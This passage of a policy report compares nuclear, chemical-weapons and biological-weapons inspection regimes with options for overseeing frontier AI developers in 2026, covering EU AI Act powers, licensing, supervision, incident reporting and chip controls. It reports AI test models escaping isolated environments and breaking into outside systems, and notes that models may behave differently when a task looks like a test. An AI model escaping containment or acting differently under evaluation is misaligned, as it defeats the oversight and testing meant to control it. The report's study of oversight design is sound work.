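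Staff losses may matter as much as any of the new rules. Crowell told senators that 510 employees had left the NRC in 16 months and it had hired only 59. Unfilled posts had reduced inspections at Davis-Besse while the acid was eating through the lid. The commissioners have also told regional inspectors to prepare for licensing work, as the agency moves resources from oversight to licensing. Crowell warned that investigators of the Three Mile Island accident had criticised the NRC for concentrating on new plants rather than those already running.

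In September, two senior Democrats, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, wrote to Nieh to ask what would make the NRC restore a requirement it had dropped (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The commissioners have said they could increase inspections again if safety declined significantly, and they have ordered a review of the combined effects within two years of the final rules. A review that early may miss slow damage. The corrosion at Davis-Besse went unnoticed for at least four years, and the plant's ratings did not reflect it during that time.

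## What happened when nuclear-style inspection was tried for chemical and biological weapons?

Governments have twice tried to build an international inspection system similar to the IAEA's, once for chemical weapons and once for biological weapons. The first attempt succeeded, and international inspectors have visited private chemical plants since 1997. Talks on the biological system collapsed in 2001, after six and a half years, when the United States rejected the draft. Yet within two years, American laboratories that kept dangerous germs had to admit US government inspectors without notice.

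### What chemical companies have to declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons, and 193 states have joined it. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). According to OPCW (2025), they verified the destruction of all the stockpiles that eight countries had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023. The inspectors also have to monitor an industry that uses some of the same chemicals to make plastics, inks and pesticides.

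The convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Companies tell their own government what they make, use and trade, and the government passes this on to the OPCW. Many ordinary chemical plants must also declare themselves, because their equipment could be used to make weapons. The table shows how often inspectors visited each kind of plant in 2024. It also shows the minimum notice periods, as listed by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

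| Plants that handle | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Average gap between visits at that rate | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents with few peaceful uses, such as sarin | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years | 24 hours |
| Schedule 2: ingredients with limited commercial use, such as one shared by ink and mustard gas | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene | 374 | 10 | 37 years | 120 hours |
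| Other organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years | 120 hours |

The OPCW completed its 3,000th industry inspection in August 2015 (OPCW (2015)), and its later annual figures bring the total to at least 4,682 by the end of 2024. It carried out 241 inspections a year before the pandemic and only 80 in 2021. The UK government says the annual number will return to 241 in 2027.

The American Chemical Society describes routine inspections as cooperative events at which inspectors check that the declaration is right and that the plant is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. In 2024 inspectors recorded no unresolved doubts about compliance, but they recommended adding information to the declaration after 108 of 200 visits. Three plants should not have been on the inspection list.

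The accounts are loose by nuclear standards. Exporting and importing countries both report their trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. For 2023 they reported 807 transfers large enough to need declaring, and 567 of these showed discrepancies.

### Why the industry helped

Chemical companies had good reasons to want a treaty. Iraq had used poison gas against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s, and some of the ingredients and equipment had come from Western firms. Companies that had nothing to do with weapons wanted a way to show it. They also expected inspections to come anyway and wanted to help write the rules.

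The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, therefore advised the negotiators in Geneva on how plants worked and what inspectors would need to see. Britain's energy department, DESNZ, says the treaty took effect in Britain after intensive consultations with the industry. Members promised to restrict trade in some chemicals with countries that did not join. When the US Senate debated the treaty in 1997, the association lobbied for it, partly because American firms would have lost exports to competitors if the US had not joined.

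From the late 1980s, governments tested the draft rules with trial inspections at their own plants, including one in West Virginia. The trials suggested that a company's most valuable secrets, such as its catalysts, yields and customers, mostly had little to do with whether it was making weapons. Inspectors could learn a good deal from a plant's layout and records if someone first explained the process to them.

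British officials ran practice inspections at their own military sites. They found that they could let inspectors into very secret places if they were allowed to cover some equipment and negotiate the inspectors' route. This approach became known as managed access, and the IAEA later borrowed it. In 1984 the United States had proposed much tougher inspections that could happen more or less anywhere and at any time, but by 1991 it was worried about its own secret sites and supported a weaker version.

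### Keeping the recipe secret

The treaty's confidentiality annex requires the OPCW to request only the information it needs. Governments can classify what they hand over at one of three levels, and OPCW staff may see it only if their work requires it. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that still bind them after they leave the organization. If an inspector leaks a company's process, the director-general can waive the inspector's legal immunity so that a national court can hear the case. But the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so the company might have trouble getting compensation.

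Governments also use these rules to protect their own secrets. The OPCW's annual report names seven of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons but calls the other "a State Party" because that country has classified its identity. It is widely reported to be South Korea.

The OPCW's testing equipment also protects companies' trade secrets. Inspectors can set it to compare a sample with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and report only the matches. A company can then let them test the residue in a tank without revealing the formula of a new pesticide. However, inspectors took samples on only six of their industry visits in 2024.

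During a challenge inspection, which any member can request, the host can also remove sensitive papers, log off computers, or limit inspectors to rooms they select at random. The United States gave itself further protections. Its officials must get a warrant if a plant's owner refuses entry, samples may not leave the country for analysis, and the president can refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Washington would find it hard to object if another government claimed the same exceptions.

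### The inspection nobody has requested

Routine inspections cover only declared plants, but a member can also ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The 41 governments on the OPCW's council have 12 hours to block the request by a three-quarters vote. If they don't, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the host to allow the inspection and provide access, though the host can take measures to protect sensitive places.

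The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, and can keep them outside the site for up to 108 hours after that. While the inspectors wait, they can watch the exits and check departing vehicles, in case the host tries to truck equipment away as Iraq did in 1991.

In almost thirty years, no government is known to have requested a challenge inspection. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty but never asked for one. A government that asks may have to reveal how it learned about the site. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused country used its four and a half days to hide the evidence, that country can say the inspectors cleared it. It might also request an inspection of one of the accuser's sites.

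*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018, after a chemical attack at Douma, instead of bombing Syrian sites. An inspection would have been less dangerous, but it might not have found much. The OPCW already had special authority to investigate in Syria, but the government still hid things from it. Syria amended its declaration 20 times, adding a production plant, four research sites and six warfare agents. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 problems inspectors had raised were still unresolved.

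President Assad fled that December. OPCW (2026) reports that inspectors, working with the new authorities, have since visited eight undeclared locations and found more evidence that the old government withheld information. The IAEA had a similar experience in Iraq after the Gulf War.

### A biological treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history, partly inside institutes that looked civilian. In 1995 governments began negotiating a binding agreement, or protocol, to strengthen the treaty.

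By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Toth of Hungary, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise. Under it, governments would declare their biodefence programmes and certain other laboratories. Inspectors would visit some of the declared sites at random, and members could ask for an investigation if they suspected a violation. Supporters hoped these measures would make a government considering a secret programme less confident of hiding it, though they did not expect inspectors to catch every cheat.

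On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not accept the text and that redrafting would not help. His reasons appear in full in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

Mahley's first argument was that inspectors would be unlikely to find anything. Only a limited number of plants make the ingredients of chemical weapons, and they need recognisable equipment because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive. But almost any sizeable biological laboratory could work on weapons, and the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites. Inspectors would visit a random sample of an almost random list, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. American officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not produce useful,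 accurate or complete information.

Mahley also wanted to protect biodefence. The United States had the largest declared programme, and he thought the draft would expose too much of it while letting other countries hide theirs.

His third concern was the harm inspections could do to drug and biotechnology companies. A plant's capacity could reveal the size of its market, and the arrangement of its equipment could show why it was efficient. A company could shield these details from inspectors, but it would have to shield so much that it might look guilty. A competitor or hostile government could also make a false accusation, and the commercial damage might be done before the company could disprove it.

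### Were the Americans right?

Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks had just spoken in favour of the chairman's text when the United States rejected it. They call the rejection an error. But the Acronym Institute reports that some diplomats suspected others of endorsing the text to score points, knowing that Washington was about to refuse it. The talks might have failed anyway, because several governments also wanted to end export controls on biotechnology in return for accepting inspections.

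James Leonard, a former American ambassador, had told Congress two weeks earlier that the protocol was imperfect but that completing it would still make the country safer (Mahley, *The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001, State Department text).

Mahley's objection to random visits is the weakest part of his case. He praised the chemical treaty in the same speech, even though its inspection body, the OPCW, also chooses most of the plants it visits partly at random. The OPCW reaches about 3% of the ordinary plants each year and spends much of its time in countries that nobody suspects.

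His doubts about what inspectors could learn from a visit were better founded. In the early 1990s UN inspectors went to Al Hakam, an Iraqi plant that supposedly made animal feed. They were suspicious, but the same tanks could grow feed or anthrax. They made progress by tracing Iraq's imports of nearly 40 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological agents. Visits had also helped in the Soviet Union, where British and American experts toured four institutes in January 1991 and left convinced that the weapons programme was real. But a defector had told those experts what to look for, and the inspectors in Iraq had powers from the Security Council that the protocol would not have provided.

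In September 2001, six weeks after the speech, the *New York Times* reported that American officials had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial parts, to see how easily terrorists could do it, and planned to make a more dangerous strain of anthrax to test a vaccine. The government considered this work defensive, but its secrecy helps explain both why it did not want visits and why other countries might have wanted them.

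### The talks in 2026

In 2022, governments agreed to discuss verification again and set up a working group that decides by consensus. The group failed to finish its report in December 2025, according to CBW Events (2025), a service that follows the meetings. By February 2026, there was clear support for another group to discuss compliance and verification from 2027. The United States wanted the new group to consider only the bans on having biological weapons and the duty to destroy them, but many other delegations wanted a wider scope (CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group*, 2026).

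In August the United States also questioned the words "legally-binding." By the end of that session, delegates had provisionally agreed on more than 93% of the text, but none of it is final unless they accept the whole report. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the countries that had raised objections in recent sessions. The last scheduled session opens on 7 December 2026, and even if it succeeds, governments will have agreed only to keep discussing verification.

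Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby argue in CBW Magazine (2025) that an effective biological weapons treaty would still need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons. They think governments are unlikely to strengthen the existing treaty soon.

### No-notice inspections at home

In 1995 an American with neo-Nazi links ordered plague bacteria by post. Congress responded by making laboratories register before they sent or received the most dangerous germs, but laboratories that only kept such germs did not have to register. In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax to journalists and senators, and five people died. In 2002 Congress extended registration to anyone who possessed "select agents", the germs and toxins on a legal list that now includes anthrax, Ebola and ricin.

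Inspectors from the Federal Select Agent Program can enter a registered laboratory without notice and copy its records. The program's slides for laboratory managers, *Inspections* (2019), explain that a laboratory that keeps inspectors out is breaking the rules and can lose its registration. Anyone who knowingly keeps a select agent without registration can go to prison for up to five years. The slides also say that an inspector "is not a 'visitor'" and will not sign a laboratory's confidentiality agreement. Federal trade-secrets law already forbids inspectors to disclose what they learn.

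The programme made 196 inspections in 2024, when 230 organisations were registered, or nearly one per organisation. According to its annual report, 8,902 people had passed an FBI records check and could handle the agents. The programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations that year.

This was possible at home partly because the government could require organisations to register before doing the work, as with nuclear plants. The anthrax attacks had also frightened the public. Only 17% of the registered organisations, about 39, are companies, so few businesses stood to lose anything. The inspectors also work for the government whose biodefence secrets they see, and can get security clearances.

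The programme says that work in registered laboratories has killed no laboratory workers and caused no reported illness among the public since 2003. But a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis in 2006, and the university did not report it. The case became public in 2007 because a campaigner requested its records, and officials then suspended the university's work with select agents.

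In 2024, 190 of the 273 reports of possible accidental exposure came from unregistered laboratories, such as hospital laboratories that find a dangerous germ in a patient's sample. Old samples can also go unregistered. In 2014, workers clearing out a government storeroom in Maryland found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s. A Federal Register (2024) notice proposed requiring people to report such discoveries.

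### Germs are harder to count

An IAEA inspector can check whether 8 kilograms of plutonium are missing, because plutonium does not multiply. With unlimited food, a bacterium that divides every half hour could have about 280 trillion descendants after a day. A thief would need to take only a trace, and could replace it before anyone counted the vials. Of the nine losses of select agents that laboratories reported in 2024, eight resulted from poor record-keeping, and the laboratory found the missing material in the other case. Chemicals are easier to track because a weapon needs them in large amounts, although the OPCW's trade figures rarely match.

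Chemical companies would have lost exports if their country had stayed out of the treaty, while drug companies lost nothing when the biological talks failed. Inspectors could also do drug companies more harm. A chemical company's secret is usually a process, which is hard to steal by taking a swab, but a biotechnology company's most valuable property may be a living strain, which a competitor could grow from a few cells.

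The domestic inspectors have a simpler job than the protocol's inspectors would have had. They check whether a vial is in the right freezer and whether everyone with access to it is approved. An international inspector who found anthrax in a government laboratory would have to decide whether the scientists were developing a vaccine or a weapon, and both might require much the same equipment. Even people who work in the same building may not know what a colleague is doing with the anthrax. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, who worked on anthrax vaccines.

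## Which nuclear features could work for artificial intelligence?

Governments claimed powers over atomic energy before any company owned a reactor, but companies were building artificial intelligence (AI) before governments claimed powers over it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others build the most capable general-purpose models, which power chatbots and software agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. They train a model by processing enormous amounts of data on many thousands of specialised chips. This produces a file of **weights**, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

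### Powers in force in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest powers. Its AI Act of 2024 has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. In the Commission's online edition of the Act, *Article 91* lets the Commission demand a company's technical documents and any other information needed to judge compliance. *Article 92* lets it test the model, or appoint outside experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or it wants to investigate an EU-wide risk. Under *Article 93*, it can then ask the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. *Article 101* sets fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for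 breaking the rules, misleading the Commission or refusing it access.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access for tests may include the source code, the weights, the computers that run the model, and anything the company lets its own employees see. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

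None of these articles lets an official enter a building. In 2024, JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* noted that the Commission could not inspect or interview anyone directly unless it stood in for a national product regulator. An amending law of July 2026 greatly enlarged that exception. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, officials of the Commission's AI Office may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They need a judge's approval where national law requires it, and can get police help.

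Under *Article 75*, this entry power covers AI products, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The officials might therefore have to argue that an inspection of the chatbot extended to the underlying model. They also have no right of entry outside the EU. They could visit OpenAI's or Anthropic's office in Dublin, but most of both companies' researchers work in the United States.

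The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market (clause quoted in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*, 2026). That exemption is now in dispute. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic then revealed that its model Claude had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, because a testing partner had mistakenly left it connected to the internet. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission sent each company two requests for information and received the replies on 24 November.

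Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The companies could answer that an accident during a test is still part of the test. But the Act partly covers development too, because a company must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models.

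The United States has no federal law of this kind. California and New York have passed state laws, but neither gives inspectors a right of entry. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow safety protocols, report catastrophic risks and protect whistleblowers, according to The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy*. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger. They must also send the office regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the Californian law closely but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

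The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release, but only by agreement with the companies. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. All five major American developers take part, but CAISI still has no permanent legal basis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Britain's AI Security Institute works similarly and cannot compel a company to hand over a model. In August the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework without disclosing the text or how it would measure models (Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for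 testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

| Power | Enter premises | Demand documents | Test the model | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on models | No | Yes | Yes, including the weights | Disputed |
| EU rules on products that companies build on their own models | Yes, inside the EU | Yes | Yes | Mostly not |
| California and New York | No | Set plans and reports | No | Partly |
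| US and British institutes | No | No | By agreement | Yes |

### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. The earliest tended to look at the 1940s, when scientists and governments first tried to control the bomb. Others deal with rivalry between states or international institutions. A newer and fairly optimistic group looks at how national regulators keep reactors safe.

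Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, argues that many uses of the comparison between AI and nuclear technology don't depend on close similarity, in response to critics who often object that the two are too different to compare. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, or look for mistakes to avoid. Some cite the Baruch Plan to show that governments once seriously discussed giving up control of a powerful technology. Even finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful.

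This is a better reason to study nuclear regulators than to copy them, and the case for copying each feature has to be made separately. Hatz also left out works that discussed the comparison without engaging with a nuclear case or making recommendations, so her sample probably includes few people who think the comparison is pointless.

### A licence before operation

A licence would require an AI company to justify an activity before starting it. Wasil and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, propose that developers show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold, much as a British nuclear operator does in its safety case.

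It is hard to say when an AI model starts operating, whereas a reactor becomes dangerous when its owner loads the fuel and starts it up. An AI company may use a model internally for months before selling it, and the hacks disclosed in July happened during testing, so requiring a licence to release the model would have come too late to prevent them. A licence to train a model would come before anybody knew what it could do, which is Collingridge's dilemma within a single project. Companies also release new models every few months, so even the 18-month deadline that President Trump set for reactor licences would be longer than most models stay current.

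Licensing the company might work better than licensing each model. A developer above a certain size could need a licence like a British nuclear operator's, with conditions on how it tests models, who can use them internally and what it must report. The licence would cover the period before release without making every new version wait for a decision. The main drawback is that a licence favours companies large enough to handle the paperwork, so the size threshold would matter a great deal.

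China already makes companies register many chatbots before offering them to the public, though largely to control political content. The closest American proposal is a draft Senate bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A power to block is weaker than a licensing requirement because officials must notice the danger and act in time, rather than the company having to wait for their approval.

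### Resident inspectors or bank examiners

At an AI company, most of the evidence a resident inspector would examine is in computer files rather than physical equipment, and someone with the right access can read those files from anywhere. For this reason, some advocates of close supervision think bank supervision is a better model than reactor inspection.

In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had a team of 15 to 20 people working full time on each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The teams received daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, met everyone from directors to specialists, and asked questions such as how a manager had become comfortable with a decision. They mainly checked whether the bank managed its own risks well, and looked at the underlying data when something seemed wrong. Some American bank examiners have desks inside the banks, though most British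 examiners do not.

Peter Wills has proposed supervising AI developers in much the same way, with powers to prohibit, delay, modify or reverse the release of a model. The supervisors could read the records that a company's own safety staff rely on, including logs of what models did and the reasoning they wrote out. They could also repeat tests that gave surprising results.

One argument for constant supervision is that an annual inspection can miss a danger that develops in weeks. Another is that companies can learn to satisfy fixed reporting requirements without becoming safer. Constant supervision is expensive, but only a handful of American companies develop frontier AI. Placing teams of 20 at five companies would take 100 people, about as many as the NRC has resident inspectors, and the companies could pay for them through fees, as banks and nuclear operators do.

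Bank supervision has a mixed record. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors examined banks one at a time and neglected how one bank's trouble could spread to others. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 with 31 supervisory warnings still unresolved, so more access probably would not have saved it. Supervisors also have wide discretion and keep much of what they learn secret, which makes it easier for banks to capture them and harder for outsiders to detect it. Regulators try to limit capture by rotating staff, making them wait before they take a job with a company they supervised, and examining the same question at several companies at once.

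Congress has considered a less intensive version. A House draft published in June 2026 would have made large developers hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, also calls for outside verification, but by September it had still not had a committee hearing (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Auditors could supply expertise the government lacks, but the companies would choose and pay them, and a company could train and start using a new model between audits. Some works in Hatz's review suggest a sensible division, with private auditors checking a company's management and security and a public body testing models for dangerous abilities.

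Continuous supervision is probably the nuclear feature that suits AI best, provided supervisors can stop an activity when they find a problem. They would not need to be based at the company, but they might still want something like the NRC's "immediate unfettered access" when they have to visit.

### Incident reports

Mandatory reports take little effort and already exist, but an incident is hard to define. California's law covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and certain kinds of deception by a model that show a greater risk of catastrophe. By the companies' accounts, the July hacks injured nobody, and the law may not have required a report on any of them. Both companies disclosed the hacks anyway, but another company might not.

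Nuclear regulators have had the same problem, and eventually made operators report many events that did no harm. An AI regulator could do the same by listing specific events that developers must report, such as a model reaching the internet from a closed test or using a password nobody gave it. Ortega, whose work Hatz also reviews, recommends that developers decide in advance which events count. The regulator should probably write the list itself, since companies have an interest in keeping it short.

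Too many reports would also be a problem. Models misbehave in tests all the time, often because the testers are trying to make them. Someone also has to compare reports from different companies and warn the other companies, which the NRC failed to do before Three Mile Island. AI companies facing lawsuits would probably report more frankly if nobody could use their reports as evidence in a damages suit, a protection that nuclear incident reports already have.

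### Company secrets

European law already treats trade secrets much as the NRC does, by letting regulators see them and limiting who else can. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality. Article 78 of the Act sets out the duty of confidentiality, which also binds the Commission's outside experts. A post on the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025) argues that confidential disclosure protects secrets while allowing meaningful oversight.

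A model's weights need more protection than a nuclear company's documents. A competitor who obtained Westinghouse's calculations would still have had to build a reactor, but someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and can remove its safeguards. A regulator that kept copies from every developer would be a very attractive target for spies, so its staff should examine weights on the developer's premises. CAISI is working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping the data confidential (Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

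The regulator also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a company that sees them can train the next version of its model to answer them well. The EU's rules therefore let the Commission make a company switch off logging that would record the evaluators' work, which is equivalent to forbidding nuclear plant staff to announce that an inspector has arrived.

### Chips and uranium

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to the uranium and plutonium that the 1946 laws controlled. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that chips are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain, while data and algorithms are intangible and hard to track. Baker, whose work Hatz also reviews, thinks verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear arms agreements if inspectors focus on things like chips and people develop the methods in advance.

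An inspector could count chips more easily than plutonium, because chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, while plutonium can get stuck in pipes. But chips give off no radiation, so a hidden store is harder to detect. They are also already in private hands all over the world. The United States restricts sales of the best chips to China, yet Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, faces allegations that it helped to get restricted chips there (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

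A chip count would also show only where the chips were. The same chips can train a model that designs medicines or one that designs viruses, so inspectors would still need to know what the owner was running. The comparison is weakest once training ends, because each bomb needs its own plutonium, while a developer can copy a trained model's weights as often as it likes. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Better training methods also keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given ability, whereas physics sets a minimum for the plutonium in a bomb.

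Chip controls are therefore a way to find the largest developers and perhaps to slow the others down. A supervisor could use them to decide which companies to supervise, but not to determine whether a particular model is safe.

### An IAEA for AI

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested an international body like the IAEA, which is among the most common and most criticised proposals in Hatz's review. Software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, AI develops faster than diplomats can negotiate, and the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own agreements. Many of the researchers think copying any single institution would be a mistake. They expect several overlapping bodies, some setting standards and others sharing research or checking compliance.

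The failed biological weapons protocol may be the more relevant precedent, because inspectors of AI, like those of biology, would find the same equipment used for both permitted and forbidden work. The IAEA's Additional Protocol shows that states will accept short-notice visits to undeclared places, but it applies only to states that choose to sign it. An AI agreement would need the United States and China in particular, and neither can be forced to admit inspectors.

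According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb spreading. They see no comparable basis for an AI treaty yet. Emery-Xu and colleagues are more hopeful, and propose a modified version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in which a limited number of states would have advanced AI, accept rules on its use and share the benefits. Other countries might distrust this arrangement, much as Stalin distrusted the Baruch Plan.

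An international body could start with work that requires no right of entry, such as agreeing on how to test AI models and define incidents. The IAEA does a good deal of this kind of work for reactor safety.

### Independence from the promoters

None of the main AI bodies is as separate from industry promotion as the NRC was designed to be. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to help American business and has made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government. Britain's institute is part of a ministry that promotes AI. The European Commission both enforces the AI Act and funds European AI development.

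The AEC's officials defended a similar arrangement by pointing to a shortage of experts. The shortage is at least as bad in AI, because companies can pay far more than governments. But a regulator that recruits from the industry will face doubts about its loyalty. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave up Anthropic shares to run CAISI but lost the job after four days. According to Tom's Hardware, White House officials were concerned about Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. The episode suggests that an AI regulator would need protection from politicians as well as companies.

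New York made the unusual choice to put its new AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The department supervises banks and insurers and has no AI industry to promote, so it may be the clearest test of whether the banking model works.

### Acting before a disaster

A regulator created early has time to learn its job, as the AEC's safety committee did, but rules written early may address the wrong danger, as the atomic laws of 1946 did.

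The AI Act offers some evidence for and against legislating early. Legislators passed it in 2024 with an exemption for testing, and in 2026 the trouble started in testing. But because the law and the AI Office already existed, the Commission could start asking questions within months, and legislators had been able to add a power of entry by amendment. This favours creating information powers early and leaving detailed safety rules until later. Information powers burden companies relatively little if the danger turns out to be exaggerated, and they help officials find out whether it is.

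According to Hatz's review, Zaidi and Dafoe found that the shock of the atomic bomb briefly made governments willing to consider proposals that would normally have seemed extreme. A serious AI accident might do the same, and officials would then be in a better position if they had already worked out what to ask for.

### The main objections

The most serious objection is that software is easy to copy. The Commission can tell a company to withdraw a model, but if the company has published the weights, people will already have downloaded them. Supporters of regulation reply that this is a reason to inspect models before release and to guard the weights closely. They are right, but regulators would still have no equivalent of shutting down a reactor once the weights were public.

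Critics also point out that governments built the first reactors, while private companies lead in AI. This makes inspection harder to establish, because AI companies, unlike most businesses in 1946, have a great deal to lose from it, and a regulator must get most of its information from them. Inspecting private companies is still possible, since international inspectors have visited private chemical plants since 1997.

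AI also lacks an accepted way to calculate whether a model is safe, whereas nuclear engineers can estimate how often a core is likely to melt and bankers have standard measures of potential losses. Edward Teller's committee started from a somewhat similar position in 1947, but its members understood reactor physics much better than anyone understands the inside of a large model. The lack of agreed measures is a strong objection to fixed licensing standards but a weaker one to supervision, because supervisors can change their questions as people learn more.

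Finally, experts disagree about how large the risk is, whereas in 1945 everybody had seen what the bomb could do. This disagreement makes it hard to justify closing a company or signing a demanding treaty. But it is a poor reason not to gather information, since some of the disagreement is about facts the companies already have. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related point that the country should not rely entirely on faith in institutions instead of evidence that others can verify.

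### Checking one claim

Suppose a company wants to start using a new model for its own research. It tells the regulator that the model cannot break into a well-defended computer network without human help, because the model failed in all ten attempts on a practice network. The company may be wrong even if it is being honest.

An inspector would first have to check that she had the right model. Developers save many versions during training, and a later version may be able to do things an earlier one could not. She could ask the company to calculate a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and compare it with the fingerprint of the version in use. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so it would serve the same purpose as a seal on a can of plutonium.

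Next she would read the complete records of the ten attempts, as well as the summary. The model might have failed because a program crashed or because the testers stopped it after an hour. It might also have declined to try, since companies train models to refuse hacking requests, so she would need a version without that training. She would also need a list of any attempts the company left out.

Ten attempts are also too few. If the model succeeds 2% of the time, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the inspector would need about 150 attempts. These would require computing time from the company and a practice network that its staff had not used to train the model.

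Even 150 failures might mislead her, because models can behave differently when a task looks like a test. She would want to compare the test records with logs of the model's ordinary work inside the company, and to know which systems it could reach there and which passwords it had. She would also want to speak privately to the engineer who ran the tests and ask whether anyone had disagreed with the conclusion.

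She would not need the company's training methods or its customers' names, and the weights could stay in the building.

In December 2026, no regulator in Europe or the United States could be sure of getting all of this for an unreleased model. The Commission's powers cover most of the technical items, but the company could claim the research exemption. The right to question staff during an inspection also applies only to products. CAISI could run the 150 attempts with the safeguards removed if the company agreed. California would receive the company's own summary of the risk, which might cover the ten failed attempts in a single line.
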